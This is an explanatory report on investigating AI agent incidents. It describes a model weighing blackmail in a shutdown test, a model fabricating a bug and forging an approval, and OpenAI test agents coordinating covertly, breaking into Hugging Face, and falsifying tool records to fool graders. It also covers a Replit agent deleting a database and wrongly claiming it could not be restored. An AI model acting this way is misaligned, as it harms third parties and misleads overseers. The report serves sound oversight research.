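Researchers have begun to apply the lens to agents. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and discovered that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. While the model was reading the relevant messages, before it wrote anything, the readout included "leverage" and "threat". The readout also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the situation as artificial.

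To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behavior, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for such words and ran each of six versions of the test 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none in 180. Recognizing the test was therefore one cause of its good behavior, but not the only one, since the model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

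They also examined transcripts from Anthropic's checks of Opus 4.6 before its release. In a session with the coding agent Claude Code, after failing to find a bug in an operating system kernel, the model decided to insert a fabricated one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception.

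In another transcript, the model had a second agent approve its action and then treated this as a human approval. While the model composed the message, the readout included "fake" and "fraud". If the office agent forged an approval in this way, a log that recorded only "approved" would look normal, but a readout might give an investigator a reason to check who had approved the email.

These examples show that the method can produce leads from realistic agent runs, but the evidence from the blackmail test is stronger because the researchers changed the concepts and measured the result. Before relying on a word such as "fraud", an auditor would need to know how often it appears in harmless runs, because an agent correctly checking an invoice for fraud might well produce the same readout.

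### From a short prompt to an audit

The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, while an agent's input can run to many thousands. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. At that rate, ten tokens activate about 2,350 features, and 50,000 tokens activate almost 12 million. Ameisen and colleagues can limit the calculation on longer prompts to the most influential features, but each graph still explains only one output token.

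A person then has to interpret the graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing that understanding can take longer. For a run with 300 tool calls, interpreting even one graph per call would take 300 to 600 hours. An investigator would have to pick a few decisions to examine, and could perhaps choose them with the methods for finding the step that caused a failure.

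Expert labels can also be wrong. Even in simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first misread some features, for example mistaking one that detects the inputs 6 and 9 for one that represents a sum ending in 5. Features related to privacy or helpfulness would probably be harder to tell apart. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* calls this work "bottlenecked by manual analysis" and proposes a way to group features automatically, but reports results for only two graphs, both about capitals.

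Each model also needs its own replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one takes about 210 hours on an NVIDIA H100 for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion. Once trained, a replacement model can be used for many explanations, but a company that changes models often would have to train a new one each time.

Both methods require access to the model's weights and activations, which customers of a hosted closed model don't have. They would have to ask the provider to do the analysis and trust its choice of what to examine and report. A company that runs an open model can do the analysis itself. Anthropic released a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open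 model.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-related computation, so an auditor who finds no problem should be only slightly more confident that none exists. If an investigator found that the phrase "as fully as possible" had activated features that led to the balance, and that suppressing those features prevented the disclosure, the company would have good evidence of one cause. If the investigator found no such path, the phrase could still have contributed to the disclosure through attention or through activity that the replacement model doesn't reproduce.

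## Incident investigations: what records allowed people to reconstruct

Most investigators have to work from logs, messages and written reasoning, because they will never see a model's activations. Probably the largest public test of such records so far followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between July 11 and 13, some of them broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the shared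 store, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

### From intrusion to attribution

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced a security incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff then found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles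 out this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

The two companies made the connection by comparing records about nine days after the intrusion began. This shows why a second recording point helps. Hugging Face's forensic team had reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from its own logs, but those logs covered only its side.

OpenAI had received warnings well before the attack:

- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
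- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package store. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

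Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the messages at the time. The relevant records existed and some employees had read them, but this didn't lead to a decision to stop the tests.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is judging the system on an incident it already understood, so the result doesn't show how well the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

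### What the investigators could read

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They had two main sources.

The first was a copy of the message board, which OpenAI made on July 20. It contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix that agents used for their messages. Most of these were fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. They and an OpenAI researcher also checked the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

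The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw reasoning of one agent. Many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators received this set only on their third visit:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | How the messages worked, and that these transcripts held only a minority of the attack |
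| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | How the large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some tool results |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much the transcripts covered, METR took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25%. A report based only on those transcripts would have missed most of the attack, and its readers could not have detected the omission.

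To build the final set, OpenAI ran a simple search for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board. METR again sampled 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them and found a likely source in the transcripts for another six. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced "well over" 95% of the board's activity. That slightly overstates what the sample alone supports, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%.

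### Gaps and false entries

METR needed to know when individual actions happened to establish which agent had made a discovery first and which had copied it. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a web server's reply, assuming that the steps between two such moments took equally long.

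METR tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The method is less reliable where an agent rarely saw a clock, and the test mostly covered places where clock readings were close together. METR would not have needed to estimate times if every entry had been timestamped.

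Many transcripts were also incomplete. Some broke off early, and others lost short periods when the agent's computing environment restarted from an earlier state. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It does not know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it identified, stopped at about 01:30 on July 12.

More seriously, agents had altered parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained falsified tool calls. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an automatic grader that they believed would read their transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

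OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But the passage also covers other kinds of tampering, and OpenAI may have meant different logs from the transcripts it gave METR. METR's account of the transcripts is more convincing because it gives specific examples and a count.

A similar doubt applies to the message board, which agents may have altered. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR considers significant alteration unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to delete messages.

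Even the two August reports don't always match. METR writes that an agent found two working login credentials on the morning of July 10, while OpenAI counts 14 for the same discovery. METR may be describing only the first ones the agent tested, but neither report explains the difference.

### Using AI agents to read the record

Three people couldn't read more than a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They searched the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people:

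1. The model read each transcript in sections and listed the entries that best showed the behavior.
2. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, looked up their context and wrote an analysis.
4. The researchers checked selected passages themselves.

The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches, so it is a model's estimate, not a manual count. Such figures also depend on how the behavior is defined. METR found interest in tampering with transcripts in at least 20% of agents when its search defined that interest narrowly. Earlier searches with a looser definition gave a figure of around 50%.

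The investigation used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR found serious mistakes in their work. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

METR also worried about bias in GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses, finding that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as routine diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this description was deceptive, and a second analysis argued that other agents had approved the change.

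The analysis also involved a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in it but isn't confident that it would have detected any. A different company's model might have been safer, but the transcripts contained material that OpenAI treats as confidential.

### Why the agents did it

Early accounts described the attack as a search for answers that would let the agents pass the test. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's own technical review in July, wrote that the agents were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report gives a similar explanation.

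METR read the agents' reasoning and reached a different conclusion. Many agents already had a way to work out the expected answers, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them, so they wanted to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Server logs could hardly have revealed this mistaken belief, because an agent looking for answers and one looking for information about the grader might download the same private dataset.

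To measure motives, METR had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have more than one motive:

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
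| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the grader to about 60% of agents, and solutions or earlier runs to about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully and notes that the two motives were often hard to separate. The order is probably right, but the gap between 97 and 89 means little.

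Written reasoning can leave out real influences, as the hint experiments showed, but two findings make the agents' reasoning more credible here. METR searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning to fool the grader and found none, although many planned to falsify their tool records. OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on reasoning. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board because their tasks were impossible or nearly so.

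The reasoning also shows that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

When an agent's behavior is caused by its training, its reasoning may not show the cause. OpenAI reviewed records of earlier training runs and found that some agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels. It believes this resulted from training with an official collaboration tool, where working together helped. The records existed before the attack, but OpenAI reviewed them only because of the incident.

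METR couldn't test whether the model that carried out most of the attack would attack again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR could read the research model's past runs but not start new ones. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the harness and instructions of OpenAI's commercial coding agent could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its level under research conditions. That is encouraging for customers, but we can't tell from a relative figure how often another large group of agents would organize an attack.

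### Access on the company's terms

OpenAI limited METR's outside investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven agreed questions. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned repairs. It also could not cover the message boards agents had used during training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators' work centered on the week of July 7 to 13.

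OpenAI was fairly open within these limits. It let the investigators interview nine researchers, attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and twice invited the team back after what was meant to be a single visit. But METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. On August 3, METR proposed a wider set of data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts, and provided the larger set only after both sides had found that the transcripts covered less than half of the attack.

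OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from omissions noted in the text. Readers can't check this without seeing the removed material.

METR took no payment beyond the free model time. It admits that it considered whether a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader suggested requiring such access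 by law for severe incidents.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed a broader investigation that would examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation first.

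### Three shorter cases

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the breaches dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. A harmful software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. An agent's trace could show that it published such a package, but finding where the package ran generally requires records from elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

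In another case with a long delay, OpenAI learned in August 2026 that a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, had been accessed in June. Even if the access happened on June 30, a company that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had none left to examine. The dates alone don't establish what information was exposed.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which offers online programming tools. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The damage was visible almost at once, and Lemkin documented the episode in public posts. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that restoring the earlier version was impossible, but he tried it and it worked.

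The agent's statement was a claim about the state of a system, so Lemkin could test it directly. A trace of the conversation would have accurately preserved the false claim, but Lemkin needed the backup to show that the data was recoverable. Similarly, if the office agent told its company that it had recalled the email with the private data, the company would have to check the mail server.

### How far these cases generalize

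At Hugging Face and Replit, the people harmed noticed the problem before the developer did. This may be common, because a victim sees the effects of an action, while a developer has to find it among many harmless ones. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and two of them involve the same company.

Known cases also probably understate the real delays, because an incident enters the public record only after someone notices it and decides to disclose it. Any incident from April that nobody has found yet would have a longer delay than all of these, but it can't be included in an average. Because unnoticed and undisclosed incidents are missing, these cases also can't show how often agents cause harm.

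Most companies would also have less to work with than METR did. Three of the four cases involve leading AI developers, which, unlike their customers, can store their models' raw reasoning. Few other companies could spend $400,000 on reading the logs, and few would have agents that discussed their plans with one another in writing.

METR is less confident about this attack than about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. Most incidents are much smaller. An experienced investigator could read the whole run behind the office agent's email in an afternoon, if the company had kept the customer's file, the blocked draft and the approval.
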